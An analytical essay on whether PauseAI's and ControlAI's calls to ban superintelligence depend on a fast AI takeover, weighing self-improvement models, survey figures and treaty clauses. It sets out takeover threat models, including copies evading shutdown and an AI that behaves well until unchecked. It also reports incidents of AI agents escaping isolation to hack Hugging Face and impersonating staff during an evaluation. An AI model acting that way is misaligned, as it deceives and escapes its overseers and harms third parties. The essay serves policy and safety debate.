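# Do PauseAI's and ControlAI's Demands Depend on a Fast AI Takeover?

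## What fast takeover assumes, and how to test a demand for it

PauseAI and ControlAI are campaign groups that want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both warn that such AI could drive humanity extinct. In the most familiar version of that warning, one AI system starts improving itself, pulls far ahead of everything else within months, and takes over before anybody can respond. Many people who take AI seriously doubt that scenario. Their doubts should count against a pause, a treaty or a ban only to the extent that the case for each relies on it.

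Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold over the risks he saw in AI. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and organised protests across thirteen countries a year later. National groups such as PauseAI US now run their own campaigns, but all share the goal of pausing development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) until people can prove that the technology is safe and keep it under democratic control. In March 2026, PauseAI's homepage opened with a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

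ControlAI puts less effort into street protests and more into persuading legislators. It is a non-profit with British and American arms, led by its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti. Its *About Us* page lists draft bills for both countries among its work. By its own count on its campaign site, *Superintelligent AI*, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and over 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

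### Self-improvement, weak and strong

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, which Burden (2023) quotes in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

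"Unquestionably" is too strong. A better machine may design a successor that is only slightly better, and that successor may make an even smaller improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection formally, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something the machines cannot supply for themselves, such as computing power or data.

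People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the research and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. It helps to distinguish a weak form, in which AI only does some of the research that produces better AI, from a strong form, in which the process feeds on itself and yields superintelligence within months or a few years.

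The weak form already exists. AI companies' own models now write most of their new code, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. But that alone is poor evidence for the strong form, because a lab could have AI write nearly all its code and still be a long way from an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that AI's growing share of research does not demonstrate a process in which each cycle's gains keep increasing the capacity for further gains.

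### How fast would it go?

A small model shows what the strong form needs. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let R be the total research done so far, and let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much research labour the chips can supply when they run it. Two equations connect them:

A = R^r

dR/dt = A

The first describes how much research improves software. If R doubles, A doubles r times. The second describes the feedback from software to research. Better software means a larger automated workforce, which adds to R faster.

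Now compare one doubling of A with the next. To double A, the workforce must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But twice the workforce is there to do it. Divide one by the other, and each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Everything turns on whether r is above or below 1. With a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

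| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Software after three years | Growth runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 35% longer | about 5 times better | never |
| 1 | the same | 8 times better | never |
| 1.2 | about 11% shorter | about 11 times better | after about 110 months |
| 2 | about 29% shorter | about 68 times better | after about 41 months |

"Runs away" means that the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so that on paper A becomes infinite at that date. The row for r = 1.2 is the one to look at. It meets the mathematical condition for an explosion, yet the runaway is nine years off, and after three years an observer would have trouble telling it from steady growth. So self-improvement can sustain itself without being sudden. (Published estimates of r are uncertain enough to fall on both sides of 1.)

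The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every date in the table scales with it. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months in a similar calculation. With that value, the runaway for r = 1.2 comes after about 41 months instead of 110, soon enough that many people would call it fast.

Ord thinks growth will leave the curve before it reaches infinity, and he gives a physical reason to doubt that it will get close. Each cycle of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems have to train the new system and put it to work. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than any exponential.

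The model also assumes that many mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing yields on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and its speed is limited by whichever improves more slowly.

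These objections mostly point towards slower growth than the table gives. Leaving out new chips errs the other way, since companies keep buying them.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Fast progress alone does not put anyone in charge. A takeover also requires a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one AI system, company or state to dominate all others and keep them from catching up. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, from an online reading group on the book, discusses wording that defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (KatjaGrace, 2014).

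How much a lead is worth depends on what rivals can do. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today, as the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Today's rivals have nuclear weapons, so *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Some analysts think it might, by finding hidden submarines or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss both this fear and the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to pass the leader's secrets to rivals before the lead is worth much.

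ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Because this definition is based on power, while most are based on skill, it already includes a good part of the dominance premise. It doesn't include all of it, because a system stronger than any single nation might still be weaker than several nations together, and two such systems could hold each other in check.

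The two fast-takeover premises, strong self-improvement and decisive strategic advantage, support each other. Ord warns that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and the model above shows how. If two developers follow the same curve six months apart, then at r = 2 the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good as the follower's at the start and almost five times as good three years later. At r = 0.7, the leader's edge falls from about 1.6 times to about 1.2. In KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

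### Where the premises come apart

Still, either premise can hold without the other. If several developers are close together, rapid progress would be frightening but need not make any of them dominant. The leader's latest system would have to beat systems only slightly older, which is much harder than beating today's. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that progress may be too continuous for any single step to provide such a lead, and that nations at risk of being left behind may turn to sabotage or even military strikes.

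Dominance is also possible without an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued this in a 2019 essay, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". The reading group's favourite example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945, which involved no self-improving technology. One member thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and that a few ruined cities would not have defeated it. The exchange shows that the size of a lead is a separate question from how quickly it was built, though it settles nothing about AI.

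The most important case for judging the two campaigns relies on neither premise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. Suppose a developer trains a system about as able as a human who works remotely. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on Karnofsky's figures the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more machines, recruit human allies and set up servers that nobody can easily switch off. A balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AI systems on every side worked together against humans.

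The estimate of how many automated researchers a company could run has held up reasonably well. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. That would give OpenAI 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

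Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate to do it. One could also object that hundreds of millions of copies of one model, acting together, amount to a single AI system with a decisive advantage, so the argument would still rely on the dominance premise. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) avoids this second objection by describing a scenario in which many different systems of comparable ability compete and make deals with one another, none of them rules, and humans still lose all their power. But Carlsmith also thinks a world with that much AI would probably be far better at detecting and containing AI systems that misbehave.

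### The test

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for AI doom to two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then deny each in turn and look at the worlds that result. To test a political demand the same way, we can list as premises the reasons its supporters gave for it. We then remove strong self-improvement and ask whether the remaining premises still support the demand. Next we restore it, remove decisive strategic advantage, and ask again. Finally we remove both, because a demand may still be supported when either premise is missing but not when both are.

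The test supposes that the fast takeover premise is false, not just unproven. It shows which demands depend on fast takeover having some chance of happening, and which would make sense even to someone who puts that chance at zero. Someone who puts it at one in ten may reasonably support a ban for that reason alone, and the test does not show that they are wrong.

That neighbour may still expect superintelligence. In the model, even r = 0.7 makes software a thousand times better in about 53 years without any new chips, and chipmakers plan to keep producing them. Ord holds a similar view. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away, but he still took an explosion seriously as a possibility. Rendall and colleagues likewise allow that superintelligence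 might develop slowly, leaving states and societies time to adapt. Rejecting the premises therefore changes how superintelligence would arrive but doesn't rule it out. The separate view that it will never arrive, which Cappelen and colleagues call a "technical plateau", would undercut far more of what the campaigns ask for.

The test must also count only the reasons supporters gave, because people can find some reason for almost any demand. For example, a halt to large training runs would save electricity, but if that were the only reason left for it, the original argument would have failed.

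Each demand gets one of three verdicts, illustrated here with proposals from outside the two campaigns. A demand *stands* if its stated reasons still support it as written. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to run certain tests of automated research systems on isolated networks, so that an AI trying to escape human control has nowhere to go. That reason depends on neither premise. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another coordinated, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a loss of control, meaning that AI systems acted against their operators' intentions in ways the operators could not reliably stop, but it was local and did not lead to a world takeover.

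A demand *stands with changed terms* if the reasons for it still support it with a different threshold, duration, scope or membership. Thresholds are often set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scope may depend on a list of precursor capabilities, which are abilities that a proposal bans or monitors because they could lead to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues also want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report on their automated research, partly to detect the start of an intelligence explosion and partly to learn how well humans still oversee the work. Without strong self-improvement, the first reason no longer applies, but the second still supports reporting with a narrower scope.

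A demand *falls* if it would have to be redesigned around a different risk to keep its support. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level general AI first. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the usual argument for racing on to superintelligence, which is that whoever gets there first gains a decisive military advantage, and the United States could not tolerate being second. If getting there first would not give a decisive advantage, that argument fails. A government might still want a large AI programme for economic growth, but it would have to make that case separately and would probably design the programme differently.

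## From 2023: why PauseAI says AI training should stop

PauseAI takes its name from an open letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, two months before PauseAI's first protest. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. They did not mention AI improving itself, and someone who expects only gradual progress could share all these worries.

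In its press release for the Brussels protest of 23 May, PauseAI (2023) dropped the six-month limit and called on governments to hold a summit and pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". It also gave extinction more prominence, writing that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. It argued that the pause had to be international because companies would not stop voluntarily and lose ground to competitors, and countries had similar reasons not to go first.

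Since then, PauseAI and its founder, Joep Meindertsma, have given several arguments for a pause, some of which depend on a fast takeover much more than others. If one argument fails, another may still support the demand.

### The TIME essay

Self-improvement comes in with an essay that Meindertsma wrote for TIME in mid-2023 with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks. Barten and Meindertsma argue roughly as follows:

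1. AI may soon match people across a broad range of cognitive tasks.
2. AI research is one of those tasks, so AI at that level could improve AI.
3. The improvements would feed on each other, with no known limit, in an intelligence explosion that could end in superintelligence.
4. People would be no match for a superintelligence, and its goals might conflict with theirs.
5. Nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, and competition pushes labs to take risks anyway.
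6. People normally learn by trial and error, but the first uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster.

They conclude that governments should prohibit training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. They would enforce this by limiting training compute, adjusting the limit as algorithms became more efficient. Development could resume only when regulators were convinced that a given model would not risk "an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover scenario".

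Without strong self-improvement, the point about trial and error is much weaker. If capability rises in small steps over many years, developers can see how slightly weaker systems go wrong before they build stronger ones. They can learn only so much this way, because an AI might behave well until it no longer has to. PauseAI makes this point in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, an undated page that was online in February 2026. This argument differs from the one in TIME because it depends on AI deceiving people rather than on strong self-improvement.

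The GPT-4 threshold depends more on expecting an intelligence explosion. It makes sense if the next model might reach human level and set one off with little warning. Labs have since trained many models far beyond GPT-4, and no explosion has followed. For someone who never expected one, unsolved alignment (the problem of getting AI to want what people want) and reckless competition are still good reasons to stop somewhere short of superintelligence, but not at GPT-4 in particular.

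Rejecting both fast-takeover premises weakens the condition for resuming training most of all. A regulator who rejected them would be convinced on the first day that no model risked an intelligence explosion or a takeover by one dominant system, and could let training resume. The pause still stands, but it needs a higher threshold and a new test for lifting it, perhaps based on whether developers can control what they have built.

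Barten and Meindertsma compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, in that you can't predict his moves but you can predict that you will lose. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, challenged the assumption that the AI would dominate, replying that anyone can beat a top chess program by first taking away its queen. Another commenter countered that an AI which has absorbed nearly all the world's information starts with an advantage rather than a handicap. Neither side can appeal to experience, because no superintelligence has a record like the one that lets us predict Carlsen will win.

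### The takeover argument

PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* gets to superintelligence by another route. The page has no date. It was online in November 2025, though its example of an AI agent is AutoGPT, a program from 2023. PauseAI lays out five premises:

1. An agentic superintelligence, meaning one that pursues a goal in the real world, is likely to exist in the near future.
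2. Some instance of it will attempt a takeover.
3. The attempt is likely to succeed.
4. A successful takeover is permanent.
5. A takeover is probably bad for most humans.

The conclusion is "let's not build a superintelligence", which PauseAI defines as AI that surpasses all humans in virtually every domain. This definition is somewhat stricter than the usual one.

An AI might attempt a takeover because someone tells it to, or because it works out that control helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI told to calculate pi could conclude that it should use every computer in the world. PauseAI also argues that a takeover can happen only once, because an AI that controls the world can stop all later rivals. A rational superintelligence will therefore try as soon as it can, and the first one able to take over will probably try.

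PauseAI's argument depends very little on strong self-improvement. PauseAI expects superintelligence to come from better training methods, better software around the models and larger scale, and says this might take decades or happen next month. It says the takeover itself might be sudden or take months. Self-improvement is only one of seven advantages that PauseAI says AI has over humans, alongside others such as speed, memory and the ability to run many copies.

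This argument for a ban does depend on one AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage. PauseAI defines a successful takeover as one in which the AI controls virtually every aspect of our world, and no single system can do that if rivals keep it in check. All seven advantages are advantages over people, and a rival superintelligence would have them too. To make the argument work without a dominant system, PauseAI would have to add that competing systems could jointly push humans aside, as in the scenario Carlsmith describes. Its concern that democracy would struggle once an AI could manipulate people at a superhuman level doesn't require dominance, but that concern isn't enough to justify a ban by itself.

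PauseAI also overstates what follows from its two premises. It writes that if they are true, the likelihood of a takeover "approaches certainty as AI surpasses human capabilities". But it calls the arrival of superintelligence and the success of the attempt only "likely". If each had an 80% chance, the chance of a takeover would be 64%. PauseAI could fairly reply that other attempts would follow a failed one, but a failed attempt would also give people a very strong warning.

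### The plane argument

Most people who come across PauseAI probably see a simpler argument, that you wouldn't board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. The figure and the demand have changed since the Brussels protest.

| Where and when | What should stop | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, May 2023 | AI development, until society is prepared | half say 10% or more |
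| FAQ, early version, September 2023 or later | systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | mean 14%, median 5% |
| Homepage, March 2026 | superintelligence | none given for extinction |
| FAQ, April 2026 | "more powerful general AI systems" | mean 14%, median 5% |

So in spring 2026 PauseAI was demanding both a ban on superintelligence, which would still allow models well beyond today's, and a stricter ban on more powerful general AI, which would allow almost none.

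In PauseAI's *FAQ*, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI researchers give a mean chance of 14%, and a median of 5%, to very bad outcomes such as human extinction.
2. Nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing, yet AI companies are taking everyone on board.
3. Superintelligence might be months or decades away, and people have often underestimated the pace of progress.
4. Being caught off guard would be terrible, so we should act as if little time remains.

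PauseAI therefore says governments should ban more powerful general AI until developers know how to make it provably safe and it is under democratic control. It grants that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either, but argues that one of them eventually will be.

Nothing in this list mentions self-improvement or dominance, so a sceptic about fast takeover could seemingly accept all of the argument except the 14% figure.

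### What went into the 14%

The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The mean for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 14% and the median was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%, which is the source of PauseAI's "half".

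PauseAI's extinction-risk page describes the 14% as the risk "once we build a superintelligent AI", one "vastly more intelligent than humans". AI Impacts asked a slightly different question. It treated vastly better machines as a further step, to which the median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years of machines overtaking human workers, and 60% within thirty. The 14% therefore covers both futures in which AI quickly becomes vastly better than humans and futures in which it doesn't.

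Many respondents took the first kind seriously. AI Impacts also described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A third of those asked called this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance". Their fear of an explosion may already be inside the 14%. Write F for a fast takeover:

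P(bad) = P(F) × P(bad if F) + (1 − P(F)) × P(bad if not F)

Someone who rejects fast takeover needs the last term, P(bad if not F), which AI Impacts never asked about. The table shows what that term would be if the total is 14%, for three values of P(F) and two guesses about how much more dangerous a fast takeover is.

| P(F) | Remaining risk if fast takeover is 3 times as dangerous | If it is 10 times as dangerous |
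|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 12% | about 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 7% | about 2.5% |

The values of P(F) come from the survey. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to vastly better machines and 20% to a dramatic speed-up in technology, both within two years, and 50% is the midpoint of "about even". These values are only stand-ins, because AI Impacts did not ask about decisive strategic advantage. The figures for relative danger are guesses, not based on any survey. Still, the range is wide enough to show that anyone who rejects fast takeover cannot keep quoting 14%.

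The calculation also treats the respondents as one person. The median is 5%, so a worried minority accounts for much of the mean, and if that minority also holds the strongest belief in an explosion, removing the belief would lower the mean further. AI Impacts probably couldn't measure this effect by looking only at respondents who doubt the explosion argument, because they may differ in other beliefs too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that AI will be a tool without goals and that we can always turn it off. Field didn't ask about explosions, but if doubts about them go along with these other beliefs, the doubters will give low numbers for several reasons at once, and their answers won't show the effect of removing the explosion premise alone.

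Some evidence suggests that fear of an intelligence explosion only partly explains researchers' worry about extremely bad outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the mean probability they gave to such outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The median answers about an explosion hardly changed, so something else probably lowered the mean. The 2023 sample came from a wider range of conferences, but Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect of this on opinion.

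PauseAI was slow to pick up this change. Its early FAQ said that about 20% of researchers thought alignment was not a real or important problem, which fits the 2022 survey. By April 2026, the FAQ said that 86% thought it was real and important, a figure that PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* attributes to the 2023 survey, but it kept the 14% figure. In PauseAI's defence, three other 2023 questions, which were directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, produced means of 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4%. But the highest mean was for catastrophe caused by failure to control AI, which is only one of the causes covered by the 16.2% question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so differences of a few points between such averages mean little.

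Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs, so fast takeover would probably account for more of the average in a survey of lab staff. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* worry that the AI Impacts results already lean towards alarm.

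### Is a smaller risk enough?

Suppose the risk without a fast takeover is 3%. Most people would also refuse to board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. PauseAI can therefore drop the 14% figure and argue that even a few per cent is far too much when everyone's life is at risk.

This is a good reply, but a pause has to reduce the risk by enough to justify what people lose by waiting. If it cut the risk of extinction from 3% to 2%, it would save 80 million lives in expectation out of eight billion, without counting future generations. Cutting a 14% risk by the same proportion would save about 370 million. Both numbers are enormous, but the smaller one justifies a pause only if people lose about a fifth as much by waiting. The plane comparison leaves out most of this loss, because a passenger who stays at home usually loses only a trip, whereas a patient who refuses a dangerous operation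 might be in danger too. The researchers who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 14% in 2022 put the chance of extremely good ones at 24%.

Meindertsma told the podcast Clearer Thinking that pausing "buys us time to think", but if nobody learns how to control AI in that time, the pause only postpones the danger. The remaining 3% also needs its own argument for how humans could lose control slowly, because a survey can't distinguish 3% from a far smaller probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much a planner should pay to remove the risk, but it isn't an independent check on the numbers, because it takes its expert estimates from PauseAI's own list.

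PauseAI says to act as if little time remains. Even without a fast takeover, ordinary progress might lead to superintelligence soon. But governments would be more likely to see it coming and be able to stop later, at a level closer to the danger. The plane argument therefore still holds, but it supports preparing now for a pause, and pausing below some dangerous level of capability, more than it supports banning the next model.

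### Jobs, power and weapons

PauseAI also has reasons that don't require anyone to go extinct. They are most prominent in PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job*, the page for a 2026 campaign:

1. AI labs want to automate every job, and their leaders say they are only a few years away.
2. AI systems already make decisions about hiring, loans, diagnoses and bail, and nobody is accountable for them.
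3. The same race could reshape the economy, the information environment and the balance of power.
4. The companies doing this should have to show that it is safe.

PauseAI concludes that work on the most dangerous systems should wait until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The page mentions extinction and AI that builds more powerful AI, but its argument about jobs and accountability doesn't depend on either.

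These reasons don't depend on either premise, but it is less clear whether they support a pause on frontier training. Existing systems make the decisions about loans and bail, and PauseAI promises in its FAQ that almost all existing AI would stay legal. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but today's models can already produce plenty of it. These harms are a reason for rules on how people use AI.

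Job loss is a better reason for a pause, because automating every job would take more capable models than we have now. But proof of safety is the wrong condition for ending that pause, since a perfectly safe AI lawyer would put just as many lawyers out of work. The pause would have to last until workers and governments had adjusted.

PauseAI discusses concentration of power most fully on its extinction-risk page. It says that if the alignment problem were solved and a superintelligence did exactly what its operator wanted, the operator could hack all computers and overthrow governments. This is why PauseAI demands democratic control as well as safety. The scenario assumes a decisive strategic advantage, but democratic control would be a sensible demand even without one, because a company or a ruler could gain far too much power at home without being able to dominate the world.

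The risk from weapons depends on neither premise. PauseAI warns on the same page that AI could design a new bioweapon, and its *List of p(doom) values* counts a large death toll from such a weapon as one form of "doom", even if no AI takes over. One group with one capable model might be enough to cause it. But total training compute is at best a rough guide to this risk, since a small model trained on the right biology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes software. PauseAI's demand still holds, but the threshold should be based on what a model can help people make.

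## 2024: PauseAI's treaty proposal, clause by clause

In the 9 October version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for "a pause on the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Most of the page describes the treaty that governments would sign to bring this about.

Four months later, the headline no longer mentioned GPT-4. In the version of 4 February, PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The limits barely changed. The numerical limits stayed the same, and the limit on capabilities, previously set at GPT-4's level, became a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. The pause could still become permanent, because PauseAI kept the line saying that if alignment turns out to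 be unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems.

Each verdict below is for a scenario in which AI achieves neither strong self-improvement nor a decisive strategic advantage. The clauses that least need a fast takeover come first.

| Clause | PauseAI's stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are liable for crimes committed with their models | They would have more reason to make models safe | Stands |
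| No training on copyrighted material | Copyright, inequality, slower progress towards superintelligence | Stands |
| An agency approves each deployment | Models may have dangerous capabilities | Stands |
| The agency approves large training runs | Protection from the risks of AI | Stands with a much higher threshold |
| No training above 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or GPT-4's expected capabilities unless safety can be guaranteed | Nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely | Stands with a higher threshold and another standard of safety |
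| The pause may never end | Alignment may be unsolvable | Stands for a narrower class of systems |
| All UN member states sign | Nobody will pause for long while rivals carry on | Stands with fewer members |
| Democratic control even of safe superintelligence | It is too powerful for one company or country | Stands for companies |
| A coalition of countries can veto a safe superhuman system (2026) | The same | Falls |
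| Limits on publishing algorithms | Risk of a "sudden capability jump"; cheap or scattered training | Stands with a narrower scope |
| Limits on hardware progress | Consumer hardware might one day be enough to train a superintelligence | Stands, but later and for fewer chips |

### Liability and copyright

PauseAI lists these two rules outside the treaty, among measures that would slow AI down. Liability works better in a world without fast takeover. A company can pay damages after its model helps a fraudster but not after its model ends civilisation, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the second harm. As PauseAI words the rule, a developer who took every precaution would still be liable for a stranger's crime. Many people will find that unfair for reasons unrelated to how fast they think AI will progress.

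The copyright ban is broader than its first reason requires. Authors mostly complain that AI companies took their work without permission or payment, and a licensing rule would deal with that. Read literally, PauseAI's ban would cover even text that a developer had paid for. The wish to slow progress towards superintelligence does support a total ban, and someone who expects a gradual loss of control can share that wish.

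### Approval before release and before training

The treaty would set up an agency "similar to the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, but with more power. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, but the IAEA doesn't license reactors. PauseAI's agency would decide whether a developer may train each large model and, later, whether the developer may release it.

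Approval before release is the easier half to defend. To commit fraud with a model, for example, someone has to have access to it, and most users get access when a company releases it. PauseAI wants independent testers to look for dangerous capabilities before then, and this testing would be just as useful if AI improved slowly. The standard of "no dangerous capabilities" is demanding, though, because a model that can find security holes for engineers to fix can also find them for criminals.

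Requiring approval before training makes sense only if a model can cause harm before it has customers. Someone could steal the trained model and use it without the developer's safeguards. Internal use is also a risk, since a company can have a model writing code and running experiments long before the public sees it. Models can also do damage during tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists three milder incidents from October 2026 on its page *Our latest work*. AI agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

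Accidents in testing are mainly a reason to isolate tests better, which a government can require without deciding who may train what. Theft and internal use are better reasons to control training. Strong self-improvement would happen during internal use, so people who expect it will want a regulator involved before the training run starts. But a lab could also lose control of an internal model that does nothing to improve AI, and a thief could steal a model that helps design a pathogen. In both cases, refusing permission to release the model would come too late. Requiring approval before training is therefore justified even without strong self-improvement, but only for models capable enough to pose these risks.

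PauseAI's example of a threshold for approval, 1 billion parameters, is nowhere near that level. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a standard estimate of training compute C multiplies their number N by the number of tokens D in the training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. PauseAI's proposed ban starts at about 80,000 times that much compute. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had more than a billion parameters in 2019. An agency that had to approve every run of that size would spend much of its time reviewing student projects.

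The same formula shows that the ban's parameter limit hardly matters. A model trained by this recipe reaches the compute limit of 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters, well short of the parameter limit of 10^12, so the compute limit usually applies first.

### How many models are over the line?

PauseAI's compute limit of 10^25 FLOP was one of its definitions of "more powerful than GPT-4". In its list of models over 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself would be over the limit.

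Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models at or above PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believes are below the limit but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the limit in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is fifty times the limit.

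The European Union uses the same threshold for a milder purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Bertuzzi writes that experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update the figure. If 10^25 FLOP is out of date as a trigger for safety reports, it is even less suitable as the threshold for making training illegal.

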